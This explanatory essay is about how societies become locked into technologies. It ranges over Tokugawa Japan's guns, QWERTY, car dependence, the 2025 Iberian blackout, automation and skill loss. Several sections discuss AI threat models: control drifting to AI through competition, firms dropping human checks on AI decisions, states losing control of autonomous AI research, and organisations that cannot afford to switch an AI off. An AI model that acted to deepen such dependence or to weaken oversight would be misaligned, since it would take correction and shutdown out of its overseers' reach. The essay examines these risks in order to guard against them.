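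Japanese villagers kept a lot of guns. In the main parts of Kumamoto, a domain under a regional lord, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 by 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

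The authorities did control how people used these guns. Domains kept detailed registers, and villages decided who could be trusted with a weapon. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish, and gave his gun to someone else. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using and had to report repairs. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out whole villages that used bows, spears or guns in disputes over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Villagers who took guns to protests normally fired them only as signals.

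So Japan is a good example of a society controlling how it uses a technology, but a poor example of one giving it up, because people kept a useful tool and mostly stopped using it to kill one another.

Scholars still disagree about why Japanese guns changed so little. lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation. On this view, peace had not made guns irrelevant. But "ended" seems too strong. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a Japanese government text, describes how gunsmiths in Kunitomo made barrels lighter and added new parts over the years. It also describes how the lord of Sendai cheated by secretly sending craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then setting up a hidden gun works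 in his own domain.

Perrin and his critics disagree about how many guns Japan had, but both accounts suggest that restraint was easier because rivalry had weakened. Before unification, the domains had been at war for over a century, and a lord who gave up guns would have risked defeat. Toyotomi and the shoguns settled boundary disputes and punished lords who fought one another. In terms of the example, a stronger power had fined both East and West. Villagers also had less need to carry weapons once their domain dealt with bandits and aggressive neighbours. No foreign army with better guns was close enough to make it dangerous for Japan to keep its older weapons.

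Both conditions failed in the nineteenth century. From the 1840s, fear of outlaws and masterless samurai led villagers to treat guns as weapons again. Perry's steamships reached Japan in 1853, and in the following years the shogunate and the domains bought modern Western rifles, which they used against one another in the civil war of 1868. This timing is consistent with the idea that peace had made the restraint possible, though one case cannot prove it.

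### How competition could deepen dependence on AI

The Erewhonian in Butler's novel warned that people who neglected their machines would fall behind those who did not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly argues that companies that refuse to let AI make decisions will lose out to competitors that allow it. As AI makes business faster and more complicated, managers will need more AI to keep up, so each gain in efficiency deepens dependence. Eventually, the paper argues, switching the systems off would deprive people of their livelihoods, and a government that removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched. Authority would pass to AI through a series of steps that each seemed sensible, without anyone having decided to hand it over.

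Competition could lead companies to give up human oversight of AI. In a simplified example, two haulage companies each make a profit of 4 per cent of revenue and spend another 5 per cent on staff who check their AI systems' decisions. If one company drops the checks and cuts its prices by 5 per cent, the other has to match the price or lose customers, and it makes a loss if it matches the price and keeps its checks. A law requiring both companies to keep the checks would stop either from undercutting the other in this way.

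Whether the careful company loses depends on how much its checks are worth to it. If unchecked systems often send lorries to the wrong city, the careful company will win. Competition removes checks that a company can profitably drop, including those that mainly protect other people or prevent rare disasters. The danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe is therefore greater where mistakes are slow to appear or someone else suffers the consequences.

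The argument that AIs would end up with "effective control" rests on reasoning rather than measurements. It compares AI with power grids, which people also cannot switch off without immense harm. This comparison supports the claim about dependence better than the claim about control, because people depend on power grids without being controlled by them. The argument about understanding is stronger. If decisions become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow, people will be less able to steer the systems, whether or not the systems have goals of their own.

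### Calls to slow down together

AI companies have described their own position as something like the dilemma of East and West. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this pledge in February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the same reasoning East uses when it expects West to adopt the weapon.

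In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI progress should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, publicly agreed. But President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

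Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. That pace alone doesn't show whether Amodei was sincere. East, in the example, can honestly prefer that nobody has the weapon and still build one, but a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way.

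Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he considered voluntary measures insufficient and wanted Congress to make the rules binding on everyone. He proposed compulsory testing, independent evaluators working inside each company, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help develop its successor. Anthropic already observes a 14-day waiting period and has delayed training its next model, but a legal rule would hold back its American competitors too.

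The ninety-day waiting period would not hold back Chinese developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, he wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six months to a year. Losing ninety days would halve a six-month lead. The waiting period would shorten the lead by less than that, since people could continue the research themselves, but it would still shorten it somewhat if Chinese developers did not also wait.

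OpenAI responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit in steps, after showing they had reliable safeguards for the next level. OpenAI also warned that without common rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones. But UA.News notes that OpenAI's statement did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

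Rivals who agree on a limit must also agree on how to measure it. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, and asked other companies to publish their figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that results are hard to compare because laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Until they solve this, a company could exceed the limit without its rivals being able to prove it.

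Competition law creates a further difficulty, because a court might treat rival companies that agreed to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that required everyone to slow down would avoid this problem and provide the enforcement that a private agreement lacks.

The example also assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and many people in the industry do not. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Google has continued to release new models. Critics of Anthropic suspect it of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. Verification can help rivals who both want restraint but doubt each other, though it won't change the mind of someone who thinks the race is good.

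### When rivals fear the same accident

A technology can endanger the group that adopts it, so adoption is not always the better choice, even for a group with rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state lost control of a very powerful AI system, every other state would be at risk too. They are especially worried about AI research that runs without people, because it could move too fast for anyone to supervise. A state that feared losing control would have a selfish reason to hold back, and a reason to want its rivals to hold back too.

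The earlier example can include this danger if each group that adopts the technology has some chance of causing an accident that leaves both groups with nothing. If West refuses, East can refuse too and be certain of 10 units, or adopt and have a chance of getting 13. Adopting is worse for East if the chance of an accident is more than 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. Both groups can then refuse without a treaty, as long as each expects the other to refuse. If West has already adopted, East will still follow unless the chance is above 43 per cent, because refusing would leave it poor and still exposed to an accident caused by West.

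Below 23 per cent, the dilemma returns in a worse form. At 20 per cent for each group, both still adopt, and together they run a 36 per cent risk of losing everything. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that real governments might accept odds like these if the alternative were defeat. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said during the Manhattan Project that the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million.

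Rivals also have to agree about the danger. Suppose West thinks the chance of an accident is 5 per cent, East thinks it is 30 per cent, and West adopts the technology. East would have preferred that neither did. But now that West has, East expects to do better by adopting than by refusing, even at its own estimate of the risk, so it adopts too. The rival that sees less danger determines what both do. Evidence about accidents that both sides trust can therefore matter as much as inspections.

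Even a smaller shared risk makes agreement easier. Without any risk of an accident, East could deter West from building a weapon only if it had a better than even chance of discovering the weapon in time. If each group has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, a 28 per cent chance of discovery is enough, because the added risk makes cheating less attractive.

Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would work, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence instead. Any state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres.

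Sabotage would work like the fine in the example, except that the rivals would impose it themselves. States would still need verification, since they cannot deter a project they do not know about. Unlike inspectors, spies do not need the other side's permission, but they can be wrong. A state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for superintelligence might attack it and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that states make their data centres more transparent to one another and build them far from cities.

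## How infrastructure makes a technology hard to replace

A town can find a technology hard to give up even if it has no rivals. If its shops, schools and jobs are miles apart, people will need cars. As a technology spreads, people build roads, pipes and repair shops for it, set standards and train workers. Any replacement has to compete with all of these as well as with the technology itself.

### Why an early lead can decide the winner

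A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that when competing technologies have increasing returns, small accidents can decide which one takes over the market.

Arthur's model has two technologies and two kinds of buyer with opposite preferences. Suppose farmers and townspeople are choosing between petrol and steam for their first cars. A farmer values the first petrol car at 10 units and the first steam car at 5, while a townsperson values them the other way round. Each sale adds 2 units to the value of the next car of the same kind, because it attracts more mechanics and fuel sellers and gives the makers more experience. The two groups are the same size, but their members arrive in random order. Each buyer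 chooses the car that is worth more to them at the time and keeps it.

| Buyer | Value of petrol | Value of steam | Choice | Petrol cars sold | Steam cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer | 10 | 5 | Petrol | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Townsman | 7 | 10 | Steam | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Farmer | 12 | 7 | Petrol | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Farmer | 14 | 7 | Petrol | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Farmer | 16 | 7 | Petrol | 4 | 1 |
| 6. Townsman | 13 | 12 | Petrol | 5 | 1 |
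| 7. Townsman | 15 | 12 | Petrol | 6 | 1 |

The sixth buyer would have preferred steam if the two had sold equally well, but petrol is now three cars ahead and worth more even to him. Every later buyer chooses petrol too, and the gap keeps growing. If three more townsmen than farmers had turned up early on, steam would have won instead. In general, a technology captures the other group when

$$\text{its lead} > \frac{\text{the other group's natural preference}}{\text{the benefit that each earlier user adds}}$$

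Here that is 5/2, so a lead of three is enough, and one side reaches it after nine buyers on average. A stronger preference for a technology improves its chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. If farmers preferred petrol by 11 units instead of 5, they would choose steam only once it led by six, and petrol would take the market two-thirds of the time.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the article, contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as they spread. Builders use the best dam sites first, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive and buyers turn to other sources. Such technologies usually share the market, and the order in which buyers arrive makes no lasting difference.

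The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, and a petrol car is worth 10 units plus 1 for each earlier petrol car, while a steam car is worth 8 plus 3 for each earlier steam car. The first buyer chooses petrol, and so does every later buyer. After 20 sales, the next petrol car is worth 30 units. If the first 20 buyers had all chosen steam, the next steam car would be worth 68. Yet each buyer chose the better car available at the time.

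A small government subsidy would do nothing to correct this, because the next buyer would need more than 22 units to choose steam, the one after that more than 19, and so on. But once the government had spent a little over 92 units on eight buyers, steam would be worth more than petrol and would need no further subsidy. A large, temporary subsidy can therefore overcome this kind of lock-in, provided that the government knows which technology deserves it.

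Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned the steam engine could pay the 92 units itself, by selling early cars at a loss, and recover the money later. He also noted that both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra users eventually level off.

### QWERTY

"Clio and the Economics of QWERTY", a 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David, made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. In Arthur's account, the American inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the bars carrying them would jam less often. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned to use them, and schools taught what employers wanted. Later typewriters rarely jammed, but a maker who offered another layout would have found few typists able to use it.

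August Dvorak, an American educational psychologist, designed a rival keyboard in the 1930s. Arthur repeats a report that it is 35 per cent faster. David cites wartime United States Navy tests suggesting that typists who switched would repay the cost of retraining within about ten days of full-time work.

In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that this evidence was weak. They said that the Navy had not compared its two groups of typists fairly, and that Dvorak, then serving in the Navy, was probably involved in the tests. In a 1956 government study, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. With further practice they improved less than ten others who had stayed with QWERTY, though Dvorak's supporters have criticised that study too. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that a much better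 standard would stay unused for long, because anyone who owned it could profit by paying people to switch.

Their objection leaves Arthur's mathematics intact but removes its best-known example. QWERTY could have survived because switching was too expensive, but also because the alternatives were hardly better. Computers have since made the layout a software setting that most people could change in a minute. Very few do, mainly because they are used to typing on QWERTY.

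### Three views of large systems

A keyboard layout is a single standard, but railways, power grids and road networks also involve land, laws, loans and thousands of jobs. Scholars disagree about how far anyone can direct these systems.

The French social theorist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak answer in a 1954 book translated into English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including machines and methods of management and propaganda. He argued that once calculation shows which method works best, nobody really chooses it, because anyone who picks another will fail. He also argued that each technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. Ellul concluded that technique follows its own logic, whatever politicians or moralists would prefer. He denied being a fatalist and hoped that people who recognised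 this would find ways to resist.

The weak point in this argument is the word "efficient", because a method can only be efficient for a particular purpose. A car is an efficient way to cross an empty town at night, but a very poor way to bring 10,000 people into its centre by nine in the morning. Somebody has to decide which of these matters more, and they cannot calculate the answer.

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, thought that societies shape technological systems at first, but that the systems increasingly shape society as they mature. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he showed how differently cities built their first electricity supplies. Just before the First World War, one company supplied most of Chicago, while London, where local authorities guarded their independence, had 65 electrical utilities and ten different frequencies. As a system grows, it acquires what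 Hughes called momentum. Investors have money in it, engineers have spent their careers learning it, and whole organisations exist to run it, so they all have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes insisted that such a system never becomes autonomous. An oil crisis or a determined government can still change its direction, but this is much harder than when the system was young.

Social constructionists reply that people keep choosing among designs for much longer than either theory suggests. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that the same bicycle was a different thing to different groups. Athletic young men liked the penny-farthing because it was fast and dangerous, and many women and older men avoided it for the same reason. Makers sold the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it started winning races. The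 modern bicycle emerged from these disagreements, and no engineer could have deduced its design from the mechanics alone.

Ronald Kline and Pinch later described something similar with cars. Many American farmers at first hated them, and some dug up roads to keep them out. Others bought Model T Fords and jacked up a rear wheel to drive a saw or a washing machine, which the designers had not intended. The practice died out as tractors and electricity reached farms. This gives some support to Hughes as well, because the users lost much of the choice they had at first.

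### How towns came to need cars

In 2019, 76 per cent of workers in the United States drove to work alone and 5 per cent used public transport, according to the American Community Survey. Cheap cars and high incomes explain part of this, as do decisions about land and roads. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of the interstate highways. Local zoning rules kept shops and offices out of residential districts, and many required every new building to have its own parking. A parking space with its share of the access lanes takes up about 30 square metres, which is often more space than the worker who parks there has in the office.

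Spreading buildings out makes the alternatives to driving worse. Suppose that people will walk 400 metres to a bus stop, so that each stop serves about half a square kilometre. In a suburb with 1,000 residents per square kilometre, 500 people live within that distance. In a city ten times as dense, 5,000 do. If one in twenty of them takes the bus each morning, the stop has 25 passengers in the suburb and 250 in the city. The suburb therefore gets few buses, more of its residents buy cars, and the next shopping centre opens beside the motorway with a large car park. A family that sells its car is then still eight kilometres from the supermarket, so spread-out buildings keep people dependent on cars much as a larger population keeps people dependent on farming.

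Petrol is proving easier to replace than the car. Arthur thought petrol beat steam partly by luck, when one or two petrol designs pulled ahead for a time between 1896 and 1898. Plug-in cars, helped by large subsidies, made up over a fifth of new car sales worldwide in 2024. They work with the same roads, garages and suburbs, so buyers give up very little. Similarly, manufacturers replaced the ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators, and households went on using refrigerators as before.

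Stockholm shows that a city can also reduce driving. From January to July 2006 it tried charging drivers 10 to 20 kronor, roughly one or two euros, each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city during the day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, then rose again when the trial ended. Residents of the city voted narrowly to bring the charge back, and when it returned permanently in August 2007, traffic fell again.

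A charge this small would have achieved nothing in Arthur's model. It worked in Stockholm because the city already had an extensive metro and bus network, which other people had been using for decades, and drivers could switch to it. The same charge in a suburb with 25 passengers at each bus stop would probably raise money but change little else.

Hughes's account fits this evidence best. Stockholm could control its traffic in 2006 partly because it had begun building a metro in the 1940s, before most households owned a car. The constructionists are right that people kept making choices, but the earlier choices determined how difficult the later ones were. Ellul's theory fits worst, since Swedes and Americans had the same engines but built different cities. Stockholm's traffic charge, with its cameras and automatic billing, could be classed as one more technique, but if both more driving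 and less driving count as the advance of technique, the theory cannot predict either.

The biggest recent change in commuting in the United States came from a rise in working at home and had little to do with transport policy. By 2023 the share of workers who drove to work alone had fallen to 69 per cent, mainly because the share working at home had risen from 6 per cent to 14 per cent. Public transport lost passengers too. People who worked at home no longer had to commute, but they still needed a car for nearly everything else.

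### The Iberian blackout

Car dependence develops over decades, and car transport seldom fails all at once. Electricity can fail much faster. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within half a minute at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, which exposed their dependence on it. Customers had been drawing 25,638 megawatts from the grid in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

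The trouble was high voltage, which makes generators disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth along the lines without doing any work. Lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, so the voltage rises.

A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Soon after noon, power and frequency began to swing. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings, but the steps they took left the lines more lightly loaded. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. They had to switch these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor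 capacity was working.

At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces a second after that. The losses came to only about 8 per cent of Spain's demand, but many of the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and triggered others. Automatic systems began cutting off customers, which is the correct response to a supply shortfall but does not lower the voltage and can raise it further. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and according to ENTSO-E (2025) the Iberian system collapsed three seconds later.

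During those 27 seconds nobody controlled the grid in Dennett's sense, because the operators had no time to bring it into the state they wanted.

The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout disrupted other sectors that depend on electricity, including gas, motor fuel, railways, telecommunications and broadcasting, according to a record of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of the Spanish parliament. Eight deaths were reported at the time. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the following two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no increase in Portugal. An earlier estimate by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, was similar but too uncertain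 to rule out no increase.

Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators have to restart a grid after a blackout with power from outside or from the few plants that can start on their own. Operators used both methods in the Spanish blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that a substation at Hernani, near the French border, had power again from France at 12:43. Morocco was supplying electricity by 13:04, and several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun to start on their own by about 13:30. Portugal's two self-starting plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Spain had 55 per cent of its supply back by 22:55, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services. Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00 the next morning.

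The Spanish energy regulator, the CNMC, called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that it had depended on some improvisation. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, in Sur in English, reports that some plants in the recovery plans were unavailable and that several plans dated from 2016 and 2017. The hydroelectric plants the CNMC inspected had all passed their tests, but the tests only checked whether they could start with nothing connected. During the recovery, some began to vibrate and shut down because operators had connected too few customers to keep them steady.

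Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that many people blamed solar and wind power for the blackout, but the government and some experts disagreed. The panel found no single cause. Spain's renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did less to control it than the rules required. Spain also let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only slightly before generators disconnected. The panel concluded that operators could correct these weaknesses with technology they already had.

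The delay in correcting them is therefore a good test of momentum. The CNMC took almost five years to approve a rule allowing renewable plants to control voltage. Joan Groizard, Spain's energy secretary, told a parliamentary inquiry that companies had opposed the rule, some of which might have had financial reasons to do so (El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026)). He was defending the regulator, and he admitted that nobody had treated the rule as urgent because nobody imagined a total blackout. On either explanation, the delay came from the settled habits and interests of people and institutions, as Hughes would have expected, rather than from the machines. Once the danger was obvious, Red Eléctrica changed how it ran the grid, at a cost it puts at 783 million euros.

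### Switching a system off and being able to afford it

The Iberian blackout was unintended, but people may one day have to decide whether to switch off an AI system they depend on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, accepts that switching a system off is often a practical safeguard. But an organisation can have the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no other way to carry on its work. The danger is greatest in finance, communications, logistics, medicine and other services that many people need every day.

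Suppose a port uses an AI system to schedule its ships and cranes, and its managers suspect a fault that would cause £50 million of damage unless they switched the system off. If the port cannot work without the system, a shutdown costs £20 million and is worth it on average only if the chance of a fault is above 40 per cent. If staff can take over and keep most ships moving, a shutdown costs £2 million and is worth it if the chance is above 4 per cent. The managers can switch the system off in both cases, but having a fallback justifies doing so on much weaker evidence of a fault.

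Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that make an interruption less harmful: independent fallback systems, people with the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. Each can be missing without anybody noticing. A second copy of the same AI system is not a fallback if it has the same fault, and it may be one more thing to switch off. Staff who never schedule a ship themselves will gradually forget how. Spain's hydroelectric plants show what can go wrong when a test leaves out the difficult part. Similarly, a port that tried manual scheduling only on a quiet Sunday would not learn whether its staff could manage on a busy day.

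Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how dependent any real organisation has become. They also point out that an off switch may be used too late, after people have acted on a system's output, or may stop only one of several systems involved. These problems remain even when a shutdown would cause little disruption.

A fallback for AI may also have to last much longer than one for electricity. After its blackout, Spain could restore the same grid, and most of it was back within a day. If a port's staff switched off its AI scheduling system because they no longer trusted it, they would have to keep the ships moving without it until somebody found the fault or supplied a different system, which might take months.

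## How reliance changes people's skills and wants

A port can keep working without its AI scheduling system only if its staff still know how to schedule ships, and people forget skills they do not practise. Losing skills makes it harder for people to correct or replace a technology they rely on. Reliance can also change what people want, which may stop them from trying to correct or replace the technology.

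### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, who watch the machinery and take over if it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves people the rare, difficult cases and removes the everyday practice that would prepare them. When operators have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal but are likely to be out of practice.

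Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched an automated process for years may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new level of output smoothly, with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Operators who only watch also know less about what the plant is doing at any given moment. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

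Even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than people can, using more information, operators cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

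In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a worry that later operators would lack their skills. If careers last 30 years and newcomers stop learning manual control, then after ten years two-thirds of the staff can still run the plant by hand, including all the senior people others would call in an emergency. After 30 years nobody can, and the loss could go unnoticed for most of that time.

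Automation can still make a plant safer overall. Suppose operators used to deal with 100 faults a year and mishandled one of them. An automatic system now deals with 98, and the operators, who are out of practice, mishandle a quarter of the rest. Accidents fall from one a year to one every two years. But if the system were down for a month, the operators would face about eight faults and mishandle two, as many as they mishandled in two years before automation.

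Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on simulators. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice with real failures. Managers who bought such a system to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for that training.

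### Experiments on skill loss with AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken the skills of experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, when the AI was on for some days and off for others, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

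The fall may have had other causes. The centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had lost skill by using the AI and it did not make up for the loss, or something else had lowered both rates.

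The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without help. If so, the problem might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with AI.

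The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned some learners to use AI and others to go without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. It covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI.

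*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and those with the hint-giving version 127 per cent better. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this harm but did not make pupils clearly better at working alone. The experiment took place in one school and covered about 15 per cent of the year's mathematics, so it cannot show what happens to pupils who use AI for years.

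Professional programmers can also learn less when they rely on AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a package of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, this group scored about 4 points lower out of 27 than the others, and it had not completed the tasks significantly faster on average. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

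How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average for those without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The session lasted about an hour, and nobody needed the package for their job. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In two pilot studies, 35 and 25 per cent of those told not to use it used it anyway.

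*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Here too, people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

Other experiments have found no harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group given tutors' hints. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, found that AI mentoring could help them manage their own learning when its rules forbade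 it to give answers. So the harm seems to come mainly from letting AI do the part of the work that teaches the skill.

It is much less clear how common this is outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that trials have repeatedly found better performance with AI and no improvement, or a decline, without it, but does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. AI companies' records of millions of conversations show a good deal about how people use the skills they already have but very little about whether they are gaining new ones.

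### When losing a skill is harmless

People have long worried about how relying on a technology changes them. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about Thamus, an Egyptian king who expects the new invention of writing to make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and to make them seem wise when they are not.

Socrates was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since very few people today could recite an epic poem. But writing gave people access to far more knowledge than anyone could memorise, including his own objection, which survives because Plato wrote it down. His warning that people would think themselves wiser than they were is harder to dismiss. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the Turkish pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how well they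 were learning.

Calculators did less damage than many teachers feared. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth-graders of average ability, aged about nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer. This suggests that calculators are less likely to harm children's skills once they have learned the basics.

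Adults who have forgotten long division are in no danger, because they can check a calculator with a rough estimate or a second calculator and can replace a broken one cheaply. Losing a skill is generally harmless if enough people can still tell when the system is wrong, and can then either repair it quickly or manage without it until someone does. People have to notice the error first, because nobody repairs a system they believe is working. So the programmers' weakness at finding errors is more worrying than forgetting the names of some commands would be. Reliance on AI in colonoscopy is worrying for the same reason, since a patient may not discover for years that both the doctor and the AI missed something.

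The number of people who need to keep an old skill depends on how many systems could fail at once. A crew whose satellite navigation breaks can call for help, but if an enemy jams the signals across a whole sea, every ship needs somebody who can navigate without them. Partly because of this danger, the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching its students to navigate by the stars in 2015. A merchant fleet that never sails near a war might reasonably decide not to teach this skill.

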